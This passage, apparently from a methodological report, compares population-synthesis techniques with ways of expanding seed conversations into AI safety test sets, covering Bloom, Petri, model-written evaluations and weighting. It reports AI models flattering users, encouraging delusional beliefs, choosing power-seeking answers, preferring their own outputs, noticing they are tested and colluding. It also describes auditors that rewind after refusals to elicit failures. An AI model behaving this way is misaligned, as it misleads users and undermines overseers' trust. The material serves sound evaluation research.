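Training a model on the seed improves coverage. The autoencoder, the adversarial network and the diffusion model recover 24 to 27 of the 44 points of recall that copying misses, but between a fifth and a quarter of their synthetic people have combinations that occur nowhere in the surveys. The diffusion model has the best recall in the table and feasibility close to the adversarial network's, even though it ran on untuned default settings. A better model can therefore improve one score without losing much of the other, but an analyst adjusting a given model has to trade one against the other.

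GPT-4o covered less of the population than plain copying did. Lim and colleagues' prompt gave the model the role of a demographic data scientist, asked it to check step by step that each household made sense, and included a fresh draw of 150 people from the seed in every call. Even if each call had returned 1,000 people, generating a million would have taken 1,000 calls and 150,000 draws, enough to show the model about 94% of the seed. So the prompts contained most of the seed's variety, but GPT-4o did not reproduce it. Lim and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to settle on the most typical combinations.

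GPT-2 is much older and smaller than GPT-4o, and the version in the table has only 82 million parameters, but it did far better because Lim and colleagues fine-tuned it on the whole seed. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters did no better overall. The order of the sentences giving each person's attributes mattered more than model size. In one variant the order was random, so the model learned to predict any attribute from any others. In the other, the order followed a Bayesian network fitted to the seed, with education status before age, age before household size, and household size before income. Compared with random order, the network's order raised feasibility by 4.5 points and lowered recall by 4.3.

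All the language models matched the margins much worse than the other methods did, and the variant with the best feasibility matched them worst. The individual people it generates make sense, but their proportions are wrong. Planners can partly correct this in the next stage of population synthesis, when they fit the generated pool to known totals. *The Fragility Of Synthetic Populations Over Time* uses a Bayesian network and a diffusion model to turn a small starting sample into a large pool for later reweighting. The team could likewise generate many more conversations than it needs and rake them to the company's totals, but raking can't fix incoherent conversations and makes them more common if it increases their weight.

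### Newer tests of prompting

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the problem extends beyond GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, although neither used the newest models.

Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026), in *Categorical Prior Lock-in*, gave two open seven-billion-parameter models up to 100 real records and had them generate 10,000 new ones. In one of the datasets, 0.58% of the credit-card transactions are fraudulent, so a faithful generator would produce about 58 frauds in 10,000 records. Neither model produced a single fraud in any run, however many examples it was given, even though every prompt stated the rate. This is worrying for AI evaluators because the behaviours they are interested in are often about as rare as fraud.

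The models also did worse than copying on ordinary attributes. Pelusi and colleagues calculated that reproducing the shares in 100 randomly chosen real records would give a total variation distance of about 12 to 14 percentage points for attributes with 12 to 16 values. The prompted models, shown 100 records, were off by 21 to 58 points. Listing all twelve months in the prompt was not enough for the models to get the frequency of each month right, and they were off by 38 and 58 points on that attribute.

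Fine-tuning helped here too. It cut the average distance for such categorical attributes by a factor of about five with one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The fine-tuned models generated frauds at 13% to 26% of their true rate, depending on the model and the amount of training data. Fine-tuning had one advantage in this comparison, because the training sets held between 1,116 and 648,338 records, far more than fit in a prompt. But a team choosing between the two methods faces the same difference.

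The larger models that Anderson and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, did better on common attributes without seeing any real records. They closely reproduced the shares for sex, age and exercise, and correctly made people in Colorado healthier on average than people in Mississippi. Both did worst on health insurance, generating far too few uninsured people. The survey is public and well known, so the models may have learned some of its results in training, an advantage they would not have with a company's private chat logs.

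### Temperature and the depth of fine-tuning

An analyst who uses a language model can choose a point on the trade-off with two settings. Temperature, written $\tau$, controls how random each word is. If the model gives candidate word $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the probability of choosing it is

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/\tau)} .$$

A low temperature exaggerates the differences between the scores, making likely words even more likely, while a high temperature reduces those differences. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, raising the temperature increased recall and lowered feasibility.

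Suppose that each of a record's 13 attributes has a usual value with probability 90% and an unusual one with probability 10%, independently of the others. At a temperature of 1, a quarter of records have all 13 usual values. At 0.5, the probability of each usual value rises to 98.8%, and 85% of records have all 13. At 2, it falls to 75%, and only 2% of records have all 13. A temperature of 2 therefore produces many more combinations, but it also makes every unusual value two and a half times as common as it should be.

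Low sampling temperatures reduce the rarest cases the most. If a model had learned the correct fraud rate of 0.58%, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would reduce it to about one in 30,000. Anything else that sharpens a model's probabilities would have a similar effect. Such sharpening is one possible reason for the missing frauds, though Pelusi and colleagues did not test it. Raising the temperature does not correct a rate that the model has learned wrongly, because it makes every rare value more common, whether real or absurd.

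The depth of fine-tuning is the number of passes, or epochs, that training makes through the seed. More passes bring the output closer to the seed, which raises feasibility and lowers recall. Carried far enough, this approaches copying. Fewer passes leave more room for what the model learned from its original text. Lim and colleagues chose both settings to maximise the F1 score, a kind of average of the two measures:

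$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

That treats generating an impossible person and omitting a possible one as equally bad, but an evaluator may weigh them differently. Someone searching for unknown failures should give recall more weight, because they can read and discard incoherent conversations but can't find failures in conversations that were never generated. A team that generates too many cases to read has more reason to insist on feasibility.

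### Counting people, and following them through the day

Precision and recall ignore how often each combination occurs. A generator that produced each of the 264,005 Korean combinations four times would score 100% on both, even though it made the rarest combination in the surveys as frequent as the most common one. Its output would be of little use for estimating prevalence.

Abbasi and colleagues therefore propose count-aware measures. If $n_c$ people in the population and $\hat n_c$ generated records have combination $c$, count-aware diversity is

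$$D_w = \frac{\sum_c \min(n_c, \hat n_c)}{\sum_c n_c} .$$

A surplus of one combination cannot make up for a shortage of another. When the two populations are the same size, $D_w$ equals one minus the total variation distance between the full cross-tables. Count-aware novelty applies the same formula only to combinations missing from the seed, so a model cannot score well by copying the seed.

The measures were tested on a Montreal travel survey of 162,588 people with seven attributes. A 1% seed contained 628 of the 4,282 attribute combinations. A standard adversarial network recovered 60.0% of the 3,654 missing ones. A variant with an added reward for turning different random inputs into different people recovered 70.6%. Its feasibility was also higher, at 91.9% against 89.8%. On the count-aware measure of novelty, the standard network scored only 47.9% and the variant 57.9%.

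The variant recovered 74.1% of all combinations, about ten points more than the standard network, but its count-aware diversity was 68.4%, against 66.6% for the standard network. Nearly all of the improvement came from producing more of the combinations, and little from getting their counts right. A score of 68.4% also means that the synthetic cross-table is off by 31.6 percentage points. The randomness of drawing 162,588 people could explain at most six or seven of those points.

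Conversations, like people's days, have an order as well as attributes. Abbasi and colleagues also generated each synthetic person's trips, choosing each trip's departure time, purpose and means of transport based on the person's attributes and earlier trips. They then checked which short runs of trips from the real survey also appeared in the synthetic data. Both of their sequence models reproduced all the individual trip purposes and at least 95% of the pairs. Of the 1,322 real runs of three purposes, such as work, then shopping, then home, one model reproduced about 45% and the other about 53%.

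The total number of distinct sequences can hide such gaps. One synthetic population contained 6,058 distinct sequences of trip purposes, nearly as many as the 6,389 in the real survey, yet it lacked more than half of the real runs of three. A generator of test conversations could likewise produce a believable range of openings and replies but few longer exchanges, such as those where a user repeats a request after two refusals. The same trade-off appeared for means of transport, where the model that recovered more of the real runs of three also produced more that never occur in the survey, about 15% against 4%.

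### When the reference population is itself a sample

All these scores count a combination as impossible if nobody in the reference survey has it. But the Korean reference surveys sampled a country of some 50 million people, and the Montreal survey reached about 4% of the region, so some of the "impossible" people certainly exist. Kim and Bansal criticised an earlier study for judging feasibility by two sets of people drawn from a survey of only about 75,000. The same objection applies, less strongly, to their own reference sample of a million people.

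The roughly 233,000 combinations missing from the Korean seed describe two people each on average, so many of them presumably describe just one. By the standard Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next person surveyed has a new combination is roughly the share of people so far whose combination is unique. If half of the missing combinations had one person each, that share would be at least 11%, and another million real Koreans would score at most about 89% on feasibility. The GPT-2 variant that scored 95.3% would then score higher than real people, which would be a sign that it sticks too closely to common types. The true ceiling depends on how many people have a unique combination, but it is below 100%, so the reported rates of impossible records are upper limits.

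The scores also depend on how finely the analyst divides people up. A person can be unusual in fewer ways with seven attributes than with 13, so the standard adversarial network's 90% feasibility in Montreal does not show that it worked better than the one in Korea, which scored about 80%.

A more practical difficulty is that both scores require a known population, which an analyst would have no need to synthesise. Researchers therefore treat a large survey as the population, hide all but a 5% seed, and see which method best recovers the hidden part. They then train that method on the whole survey to generate the final synthetic population. This works if the survey resembles the country as the seed resembles the survey. An AI company could run the same test on its own logs by sorting 100,000 conversations by topic, mood, language and so on, hiding all but a few, and checking how many of the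 hidden combinations its generator produces.

The team with 20 conversations has no confidential data to protect, but it has too few records to train a model. Even the 1% seed in Montreal held about 1,600 people, and the Korean seed held more than 50,000. With 20 records, the team can draw up a Bayesian network by hand and justify each link it leaves out, or it can prompt a language model and rely on what the model has already learned.

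## Generating test cases from seeds with a language model

The team has to make several decisions when it prompts a language model to expand 20 conversations into 1,000: what to show the model, whether to choose each case's topic and mood before generating the text, how many variants to generate from one scenario, and which cases to discard. Each decision changes the mix of test cases and therefore the failure rate the team measures.

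### Model-written questions

Evaluators first used language models to write short questions. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, had Anthropic's models write 154 datasets for testing how other models behave. For 133 of them, the researchers gave the generator no examples, only a phrase such as "is agreeable" or "subscribes to Christianity". They prompted it for statements that a person of that description would agree with and others would not, and used a second prompt for the reverse. Fixing the expected answer before the model wrote each statement let them balance the two answers in each dataset.

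For each answer, the researchers generated 5,000 statements, using a temperature of 1.4 to vary the output. A preference model, trained to predict which of two replies people would find more helpful, then estimated how likely each statement was to have the right label. They kept the 500 most likely per answer, or at most 1,000 of every 10,000 statements. Three crowdworkers checked each statement in a sample from each dataset. By majority vote, 95.5% of the statements had the correct label and 94.5% had an unambiguous one. The average relevance rating was 4.4 out of 5.

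The filter reduced variety because the preference model sometimes favoured the most typical statements. Crowdworkers noticed that most statements tested strong versions of a trait. The generator could also follow an instruction but produce poor tests. When the researchers wanted statements that someone who shares the philosopher Derek Parfit's beliefs would reject, it often wrote ones that almost anybody would reject, such as "I support slavery". These statements are labelled correctly but can't distinguish a follower of Parfit from most other people.

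One of the datasets is a true expansion of a seed, Winogender, a hand-made set of 60 sentences that tests whether a model links occupations to genders. Each sentence has an occupation, a second person and a missing pronoun. Perez and colleagues expanded the set to about 3,000 sentences. Their model had trouble meeting all the grammatical requirements at once, so they spent 40 hours building a series of generation and filtering steps. In human checks, 97–100% of the new sentences met each of five criteria. The larger set gave about the same picture of gender bias as the original, with narrower confidence intervals. Expansion can therefore preserve a measurement, at least when the cases have a form this rigid, though a conversation about a medicine can vary in many more ways.

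In 2024, researchers audited a related Anthropic collection of 24,500 multiple-choice questions on risks from advanced AI. People wrote about a third of the questions and models wrote the rest. The auditors found model-written answer choices with hints attached, such as "CORRECT" or "PICK THIS", along with stray formatting tags, answers without a question, and identical questions that appeared ten or more times. The human-written and model-written questions also differed in style and subject. A simple classifier could tell them apart 99% of the time from their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). Crowdworkers who rate one question at a time would notice a stray tag, but they are unlikely to notice repetition or a uniform style.

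The source of the questions also affected the results. Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. The auditors found inverted answer keys in the power-seeking category too. Inverting a key turns 12% into 88%, so wrong labels may explain part of that gap. The auditors did not treat the human-written questions as the standard, and a language-model judge rated their quality lower, at an average of 7.2 out of 10 against 8.1 for the model-written ones.

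The auditors proposed four measures for such datasets. One is the judge's quality score. Another, limit testing, asks a model to answer each question as well and then as badly as it can, and flags questions where its answers hardly change. The other two measure variety. The first compares the smallest box that contains all the embeddings with the whole embedding space, so a single odd question can raise it. The second measures how evenly the embeddings spread:

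$$D = -\frac{1}{\ln d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i ,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $p_i$ is the share of the total variance that lies along the $i$-th principal direction. $D$ is 1 if the questions vary equally in every direction and 0 if they all lie on one line. Neither measure compares the questions with anything real users ask.

The auditors then regenerated the questions with newer models. They requested 40 at a time, so that the model could see what it had already written, and showed it five examples drawn at random from a hand-written pool. They also added one of 15 random instructions, such as presenting a moral dilemma or setting the question in a particular historical period, and discarded any question the judge scored below 7. The average quality score rose to 8.5, but variety hardly changed. The box measure rose by 2.9% on average and the evenness measure fell by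 1%.

### Bloom's four stages

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) automated the same work for whole conversations. The researcher writes a configuration file that describes the behaviour and can include example transcripts. (The whole file is called a seed in *Bloom*, but here the word means only the examples.) In the understanding stage, a model reads the file and explains how the behaviour comes about and what happens in each example. In the ideation stage, a model invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user, instructions for the target model and any tools it can use. In the rollout stage, a model plays the user and makes up the results of any tools, while the target model answers as itself. In the judgment stage, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that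 score 7 or more.

One of Bloom's published benchmarks measures delusional sycophancy, in which an assistant encourages a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. Its seed is two real examples of sycophancy about health. Claude Opus 4.1 used these and a one-sentence definition to produce three sets of 100 five-turn conversations for each of 16 models. Anthropic reported an elicitation rate of 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

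A diversity setting controls what fraction of the cases are separate ideas. For $n$ cases and a diversity of $\delta$, the ideation model generates $\delta n$ base scenarios, each of which yields $1/\delta$ cases, including itself. With 50 cases and a diversity of 0.2, the model generates ten base scenarios and perturbs each one four times to make five versions. The team's plan of 50 variants for each of 20 conversations amounts to a diversity of 0.02. At 0.2, its 1,000 cases would come from 200 base scenarios. An evaluator learns less from perturbed copies than from the same number of separate scenarios, and how much less depends on how similar the target model's responses to the copies are. When Gupta and colleagues ran five versions of each of ten scenarios, scores varied little between versions if the scenario's average was very high or very low, but varied considerably if it was in the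 middle.

In the current version, documented in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the researcher names the variations. Five base scenarios plus two variations of each make 15 cases. The built-in variations are "noise", which changes a detail such as the user's name, and "emotional pressure", which adds urgency or distress. Researchers can define others, such as a user who claims to be a manager. Naming the variations lets the team compare the same scenario with and without distress, instead of learning only that the score changed. The comparison is still approximate, because a model plays the user and the conversation can go differently each time. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom's automated generation for tests that must change exactly one word.

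### Planted quirks and human scores

To check whether Bloom detects behaviour that is really there, Gupta and colleagues gave Claude models hidden instructions to adopt ten quirks, such as flattering the user or defending the dignity of inanimate objects. They ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with its ordinary counterpart, and repeated the experiment three times. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the altered one.

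This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers used the same description to instruct the altered model and to configure Bloom. The generator therefore had an exact description of the behaviour to look for. A team testing its own assistant might describe the failure slightly wrongly, and the experiment gives little evidence of how much that would matter.

Example transcripts made no noticeable difference to how well Bloom separated the models, but they clearly affected a test of self-preference, in which a model judges several options and one is its own. Adding a single example raised the elicitation rate, and further examples of the same kind added little. Without an example, the generator chose a different format, such as three anonymous research abstracts, one of which described a training method like Claude's. So an example directs the generator to one way of producing the behaviour.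 Meridian Labs recommends two to five examples that show different sides of the behaviour and says they considerably improve the scenarios. The team therefore has reason to show the generator a few varied conversations from its 20 at a time and to change the selection between calls.

The judge needs checking as well. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared the resulting ranking with those of 11 judge models, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. In Anthropic's chart of the results, GPT-5 is at 0.47 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B is at 0.23. The researchers had used the Claude models' mistakes to refine the judge's instructions, which probably helped those models.

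With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.86 runs from about 0.74 to 0.93. The transcripts cover 12 behaviours, with only three or four for each, so the correlation can't show that the judge is reliable on any particular behaviour. It also wouldn't reveal a judge that scored everything two points too high, even though that would raise every elicitation rate. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared low, middle and high scores, and found that Opus 4.1's scores agreed best with human scores at the two ends of the scale. The team would need to score some of its own transcripts by hand, particularly those near the threshold of 7.

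None of these checks shows whether an elicitation rate is close to the rate in real use. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that there is generally no ground truth for how prevalent a behaviour is in the models they test. The rollout model also steers conversations towards the behaviour, so a rate of 40% means that the tested model misbehaved in 40% of conversations designed to make it do so.

### How the choice of generator changes the test

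Gupta and colleagues also had four models each write 100 political scenarios from the same description. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly wrote questions that ask for an opinion, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly wrote questions about policy. Grok 4 produced the most questions with a Democratic slant, Kimi K2 the most with a conservative slant, and GPT-5's were almost all neutral. A target model that stays balanced on neutral questions but not on slanted ones would therefore look less biased if GPT-5 had written the test.

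Other settings had similar effects. Adding two politically loaded examples, one from each side, made the generated questions more loaded in both directions, but the mix of topics stayed about the same. Giving the generator web search and pointing it to the two parties' websites made the questions neutral and mostly about policy. No configuration produced many questions about culture, so switching configurations would not have filled that gap.

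The choice of model to play the user also affects the result. Four models each played the user in the same 50 scenarios for each of three quirks, with the same judge. One quirk was growing steadily more cheerful during a conversation. The altered and ordinary models differed by about one point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, and by about six when the other models did. An evaluator who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the altered model barely had the quirk.

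Comparisons between target models are more stable than the rates themselves, but some changes of setting still alter them. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by self-preference under different settings and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if the order never changes and 0 if there is no agreement. $W$ was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and only 0.38 when they varied how much the evaluating model reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 ranked as least biased in nearly every configuration, while the other three changed places. The developers therefore ask researchers to publish the full configuration with any Bloom result. All the models in these experiments date from 2025, and a newer generator will have its own preferences.

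### Petri's seed instructions

Petri, the companion tool, starts from a different kind of seed, a short text called a seed instruction that tells an auditor model what to try. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* gives the example of a paragraph about sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode. The auditor uses this paragraph to invent the user, write the target model's instructions and hold a conversation of up to 30 turns. If the target model resists, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. A judge then scores the transcript on 38 dimensions, including some unrelated to the seed instruction.

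Petri is meant to find behaviour that nobody has described yet. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a problem and Bloom to measure it. Rewinding the conversation after a refusal makes sense in a search, but it would distort a failure rate, because real users can rarely remove a refusal from the conversation.

Petri began with 111 seed instructions in October 2025. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 on subjects such as collusion between AI systems and conflicts between professional duty and ethics, bringing the total to 181. Anthropic has since released Petri 3.0, which incorporates Bloom, and handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools. The current documentation lists more than 170 built-in instructions.

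Anthropic's researchers collect ideas for these instructions from real incidents and safety research, then try rough drafts on a few models. They sometimes include older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily, to see whether an instruction can produce the behaviour at all. They then read the transcripts and revise the instruction wherever the auditor did something unintended. Like the team's 20 conversations, the resulting library is weighted towards situations in which some model has already misbehaved.

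A model's average score therefore depends on the library. If 10 of 181 instructions could bring out a certain behaviour, adding 10 more like them would nearly double the average score for that behaviour without any change in the model. *Petri 2.0* calls the number of relevant instructions largely arbitrary and advises comparing models with each other instead of interpreting the scores on their own.

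A large library can also miss behaviours its writers did not anticipate. *Distill to Detect* (2026) tested models with hidden preferences and found the 111 original instructions unsuitable because they target misaligned behaviour rather than unusual preferences. It replaced them with five new instructions and ran each six times. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used one instruction per known failure, each telling the auditor to invent a fresh scenario and avoid familiar templates, so the variety has to come from the auditor model rather than the seed writer.

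Researchers often use only part of the library. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) removed 32 of the 181 instructions as unsuitable and drew 50 of the remaining 149 at random for one set of experiments. For another set, it used the 12 that best suited a coding assistant and added 12 rephrased versions, so that the results would depend less on the exact wording. The team could likewise word its prompt to the generator in a few ways and pool the results, as Perez and colleagues recommend.

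### Getting more variety from the generator

Sending a model the same prompt 1,000 times to get 1,000 cases can produce little variety. *SimpleStrat*, which presents a method for more varied output, reports that a model asked to play rock, paper, scissors chose rock 99 times out of 100. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes how output narrows when a model answers the same request repeatedly without access to its earlier answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to training. People who rate a model's answers tend to prefer familiar-sounding text, so training on their ratings makes the most typical answer even more likely.

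An evaluator can instead fix some attributes before the model writes anything. With an attribute grid, the team picks a cell, such as a distressed user asking about health in Portuguese, and the model writes a conversation to match. Each chosen cell then gets a case, provided the model follows the instruction. But the grid can contain impossible combinations, and it controls only the attributes that someone thought to list. Within a cell, the model will still tend to write the most typical distressed user. A set of 1,000 cases is also too small to cover all of the team's 1,200 cells.

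Perez and colleagues tested whether models repeat a user's political views. They had a model write 300 first-person biographies of liberals and 300 of conservatives, then placed each biography before each of 17 political questions. This produced 10,200 test cases, but they covered only those 17 questions.

Persona conditioning replaces the grid with a long list of described people, and the generator writes as one of them each time. Each persona combines many attributes, including some that no grid would list. However, some kinds of people appear in the list more often than others, and these proportions may not suit the evaluation. Even the Korean personas that Song and Hong checked, which closely match the country's population, would not match the people who use a particular chatbot.

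Another approach is to ask for many answers in a single reply, so that the model can avoid repeating itself. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) found that this consistently made synthetic data more varied and more useful for training. Optimising the prompt for variety alone made the wording more varied on every task, but made the data more useful only on some.

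Verbalized sampling also asks the model to state a probability for each answer in the list. Zhang and colleagues reported that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting. Later comparisons suggest that most of the gain comes from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with simply asking for all possible answers to questions that have many. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possibilities, and a version with probabilities covered 87.2%. With the original verbalized-sampling prompt, coverage was 76.3% for the plain request and 77.6% with probabilities. The stated probabilities are of little use to the team as weights because they are a model's guesses, not counts of real conversations.

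In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) have the model write a string of random characters and then derive its choice from the string. They developed the method for tasks that require a model to choose among options with given probabilities, which models otherwise do badly. For an evaluator who runs the generator from a program, it is simpler to let the program make the random choice.

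That is the idea behind the strongest results so far. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, have the model name several decisions that will shape a response, such as a story's setting and its main character. For the first decision, the model lists distinct options and a random number generator picks one. The model then lists options for the second decision in view of the first choice, and so on, before it writes the text. In symbols, if $z_t$ is the choice made at step $t$ and $x$ is the prompt,

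$$q(z_1,\dots,z_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q(z_t \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}) .$$

A Bayesian network draws attributes in order in much the same way, but it takes their probabilities from the seed. Here the language model supplies the options, and one is picked at random with equal probability.

Geng and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct responses. It is 1 if all the responses are alike and equals the number of responses if they have nothing in common. To stop nonsense from counting as variety, they included only responses with at least 95% of the average quality of direct sampling. On everyday open-ended requests, with 256 responses per request from Claude Opus 4.8, their method scored 7.1 times as high as sending the same prompt repeatedly. It needed about 55 responses to match the variety of 256 from list prompting, about 23 to match personas,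 12 to match verbalized sampling and 7 to match random strings. Each of its responses takes several rounds of listing and choosing, so the saving in computation is smaller than the saving in responses.

They then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table shows the effective number of distinct responses out of 128 from Opus 4.8.

| How the model and the dice choose | Everyday requests | Fiction | Images |
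|---|---|---|---|
| Options depend on earlier choices, dice choose | 10.6 | 10.1 | 8.2 |
| Options ignore earlier choices, dice choose | 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| Model lists complete plans | 7.6 | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| Model chooses from its own list | 5.3 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| Model decides without a list | 5.7 | 7.5 | 5.5 |

Replacing the dice with the model's own "random" choice halved the score on everyday requests, because the model kept choosing from the middle of its list. An attribute grid whose columns are filled independently resembles the method in the second row, which did nearly as well as the full method for images but clearly worse for the other two. Once a scenario gives an assistant access to a company's payroll, the next decision can be about a late salary or a duplicated payment, which a general list would be unlikely to include.

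Raising the temperature did not work as a substitute. In tests with GPT-OSS-120B, 128 ordinary responses to an everyday request had an effective number of 2.4, and the best high-temperature setting raised this to 3.5. For fiction, every high-temperature setting lowered the score, in one case to 0.03, presumably because hardly any stories passed the quality check.

These results make prompting look more promising than it did with the Korean travel surveys, where GPT-4o, shown samples of the data, covered less of the population than plain copying did. Geng and colleagues found that larger Qwen 3.5 models gave less varied answers to everyday requests than smaller ones under direct sampling, but more varied answers with the dice, because they were better at following the instruction to list distinct options. But the experiments did not include safety tests, and a high Vendi score doesn't show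 that the responses resemble what users write.

Fair dice also make rare options as common as ordinary ones. That suits a search for unknown failures, but the team should weight the options by their real frequency when estimating prevalence. It could draw topic and mood from its fitted table, so that 78 of every 1,000 cases involve a distressed user with a health question, and let the model list options only for details that nobody has counted. Those details would have arbitrary proportions, which the team should record along with the choices.

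### Checking seeds and discarding cases

Expansion multiplies any mistake in the seed. With 50 variants per conversation, one badly chosen example affects 5% of the team's test set. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether language models are fair, reports that reviewers checked 25 groups of question templates before use and found faults in 24. In a first attempt, a second reviewer marked nine groups "accepted" despite having ticked a failed check, so the researchers rebuilt the form to work out the verdict from the answers.

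After generation, evaluators discard duplicates, cases with wrong labels, and scenarios that a judge finds irrelevant or unrealistic. Petri Bloom saves its scenarios as readable files, so a researcher can delete or rewrite them before running any tests. Reading a sample of the discarded cases is just as useful, because a filter rarely removes all kinds of case at the same rate. Suppose 200 of the team's 1,000 candidates are messy, with half-finished sentences and pasted error logs, and 800 are tidy. If a quality filter keeps 90% of the tidy cases and 45% of the messy ones, the messy share falls from 20% to 11%, even though real users may write that way more often than the generator does.

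Filtering can also change the measured failure rate. In Bloom's test of self-preference, Gupta and colleagues removed transcripts that the judge had marked as unrealistic, as invalid tests, or as showing evaluation awareness in the target model. The elicitation rate rose slightly because the target model had shown less self-preference in the removed transcripts. There are good reasons to remove them, but evaluators should choose their filters before seeing the target model's scores and report the rate with and without filtering.

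## Which assumptions of survey synthesis fail for language-model output

A planner who fills a synthetic city from a fitted table relies on five assumptions: the seed is a probability sample, the totals are known, she can list the cells, the links between attributes come from the seed, and each record is an independent draw. If these hold, she can estimate how far the city is from the truth. The team's 1,000 conversations are also a seed expanded to match totals, but none of the assumptions holds for them as it stands. The team can measure much of the resulting error and avoid some of it.

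### A seed picked for its failures

In a probability sample, every household has a known chance of selection. Weighting each record by one over that chance gives unbiased estimates of the average of every attribute, including those nobody controlled for. Fitting to census totals then mainly reduces noise.

When nobody knows the chances, fitting has to remove the bias too, and that takes a further condition. Let $x$ be the attributes whose totals the team fits, $y$ whether the assistant misbehaves, and $\delta = 1$ if a conversation enters the seed. *Functional Calibration under Non-Probability Survey Sampling* (2022) states the condition as

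$$\Pr(\delta = 1 \mid x, y) = \pi(x),$$

and *Soft calibration for selection bias problems under mixed-effects models* (2022) relies on the same one. Two conversations with the same topic and mood must be equally likely to enter the seed, whether or not the assistant misbehaved in them. No choice of fitting method avoids such assumptions. Little and Wu (1991), in *Models for Contingency Tables with Known Margins*, compared raking with three alternatives and showed that each is the maximum-likelihood method for one particular model of how the sampled population differs from the target.

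The team chose its 20 conversations because the old assistant misbehaved in them, so any weighted average of them gives the old assistant a failure rate of 100%. The new model's replies didn't affect the choice, but selection still matters because whatever made a conversation hard for the old model may make it hard for the new one. For example, if users make a mistaken claim in 5% of calm coding conversations, and the new model misbehaves in 10% of those and 0.1% of the rest, its real failure rate in that cell is 0.6%. If 60% of the seed conversations in the cell contain a mistaken claim, and the variants keep it, the test set will show a rate of about 6%. Fitting topic and mood doesn't correct this error, because mistaken claims are overrepresented within the cell. If the company had also counted mistaken claims in that cell, weighting by that count would correct the estimate to 0.6%.

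*For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) measures how much error fitting corrects in practice. It compares over 30,000 interviews from volunteer online panels with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys. The unweighted answers were off by 8.4 percentage points on average, and no weighting procedure got this below 6. Adding political attributes, such as party and voter registration, to the usual demographic ones removed a further 1.4 points, while replacing raking with a more elaborate method never removed more than 0.3. With 8,000 interviews instead of 2,000, the average margin of error after raking fell from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the bias stayed at 6.3. Likewise, a team that generates 10,000 cases instead of 1,000 can expect a narrower interval but the same bias.

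Survey methodologists often check for this kind of bias by comparing their weighted estimates with national figures for attributes they did not use in the weighting (U.S. Census Bureau, 2022). The team could hold back one of its totals, such as the share of conversations with an uploaded file, fit the weights to the others, and see how close the weighted set comes to the held-back total. A large gap would mean that something other than the fitted attributes affected selection. A close match is weaker evidence, since uploaded files may have little to do with failures. The held-back attribute should be one that plausibly makes the assistant misbehave.

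### Totals for a population nobody has counted

A census office tries to count everyone, at one date and by published definitions. There is no census of AI use, though the companies' own statistics have improved a good deal since 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations and found that nearly 80% were about practical guidance, information seeking or writing. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) now gives topic shares based on messages up to September 2026, with breakdowns by work use and age. It covers accounts that individuals manage and leaves out enterprise use and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorts Claude conversations by purpose and by more than 30 kinds of output, but warns that chat transcripts no longer fully capture use because many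 sessions are now long agentic tasks.

A team without its own counts could take margins for subject and purpose from these releases, but it would find much less about what a safety test depends on, such as whether the user is distressed, mistaken or about to do something irreversible. The units also differ, because OpenAI samples messages, while each of the team's records is a conversation. If coding conversations average 20 user messages and health conversations average four, an even split of conversations is 83% coding when counted by message.

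The figures also go out of date quickly. Writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT messages over the period that Chatterji and colleagues studied, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24% of traffic in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026. A single product release can also change what people use a model for. Multimedia requests rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after a new image tool came out in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Some changes happen within days. Personal use makes up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, and tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

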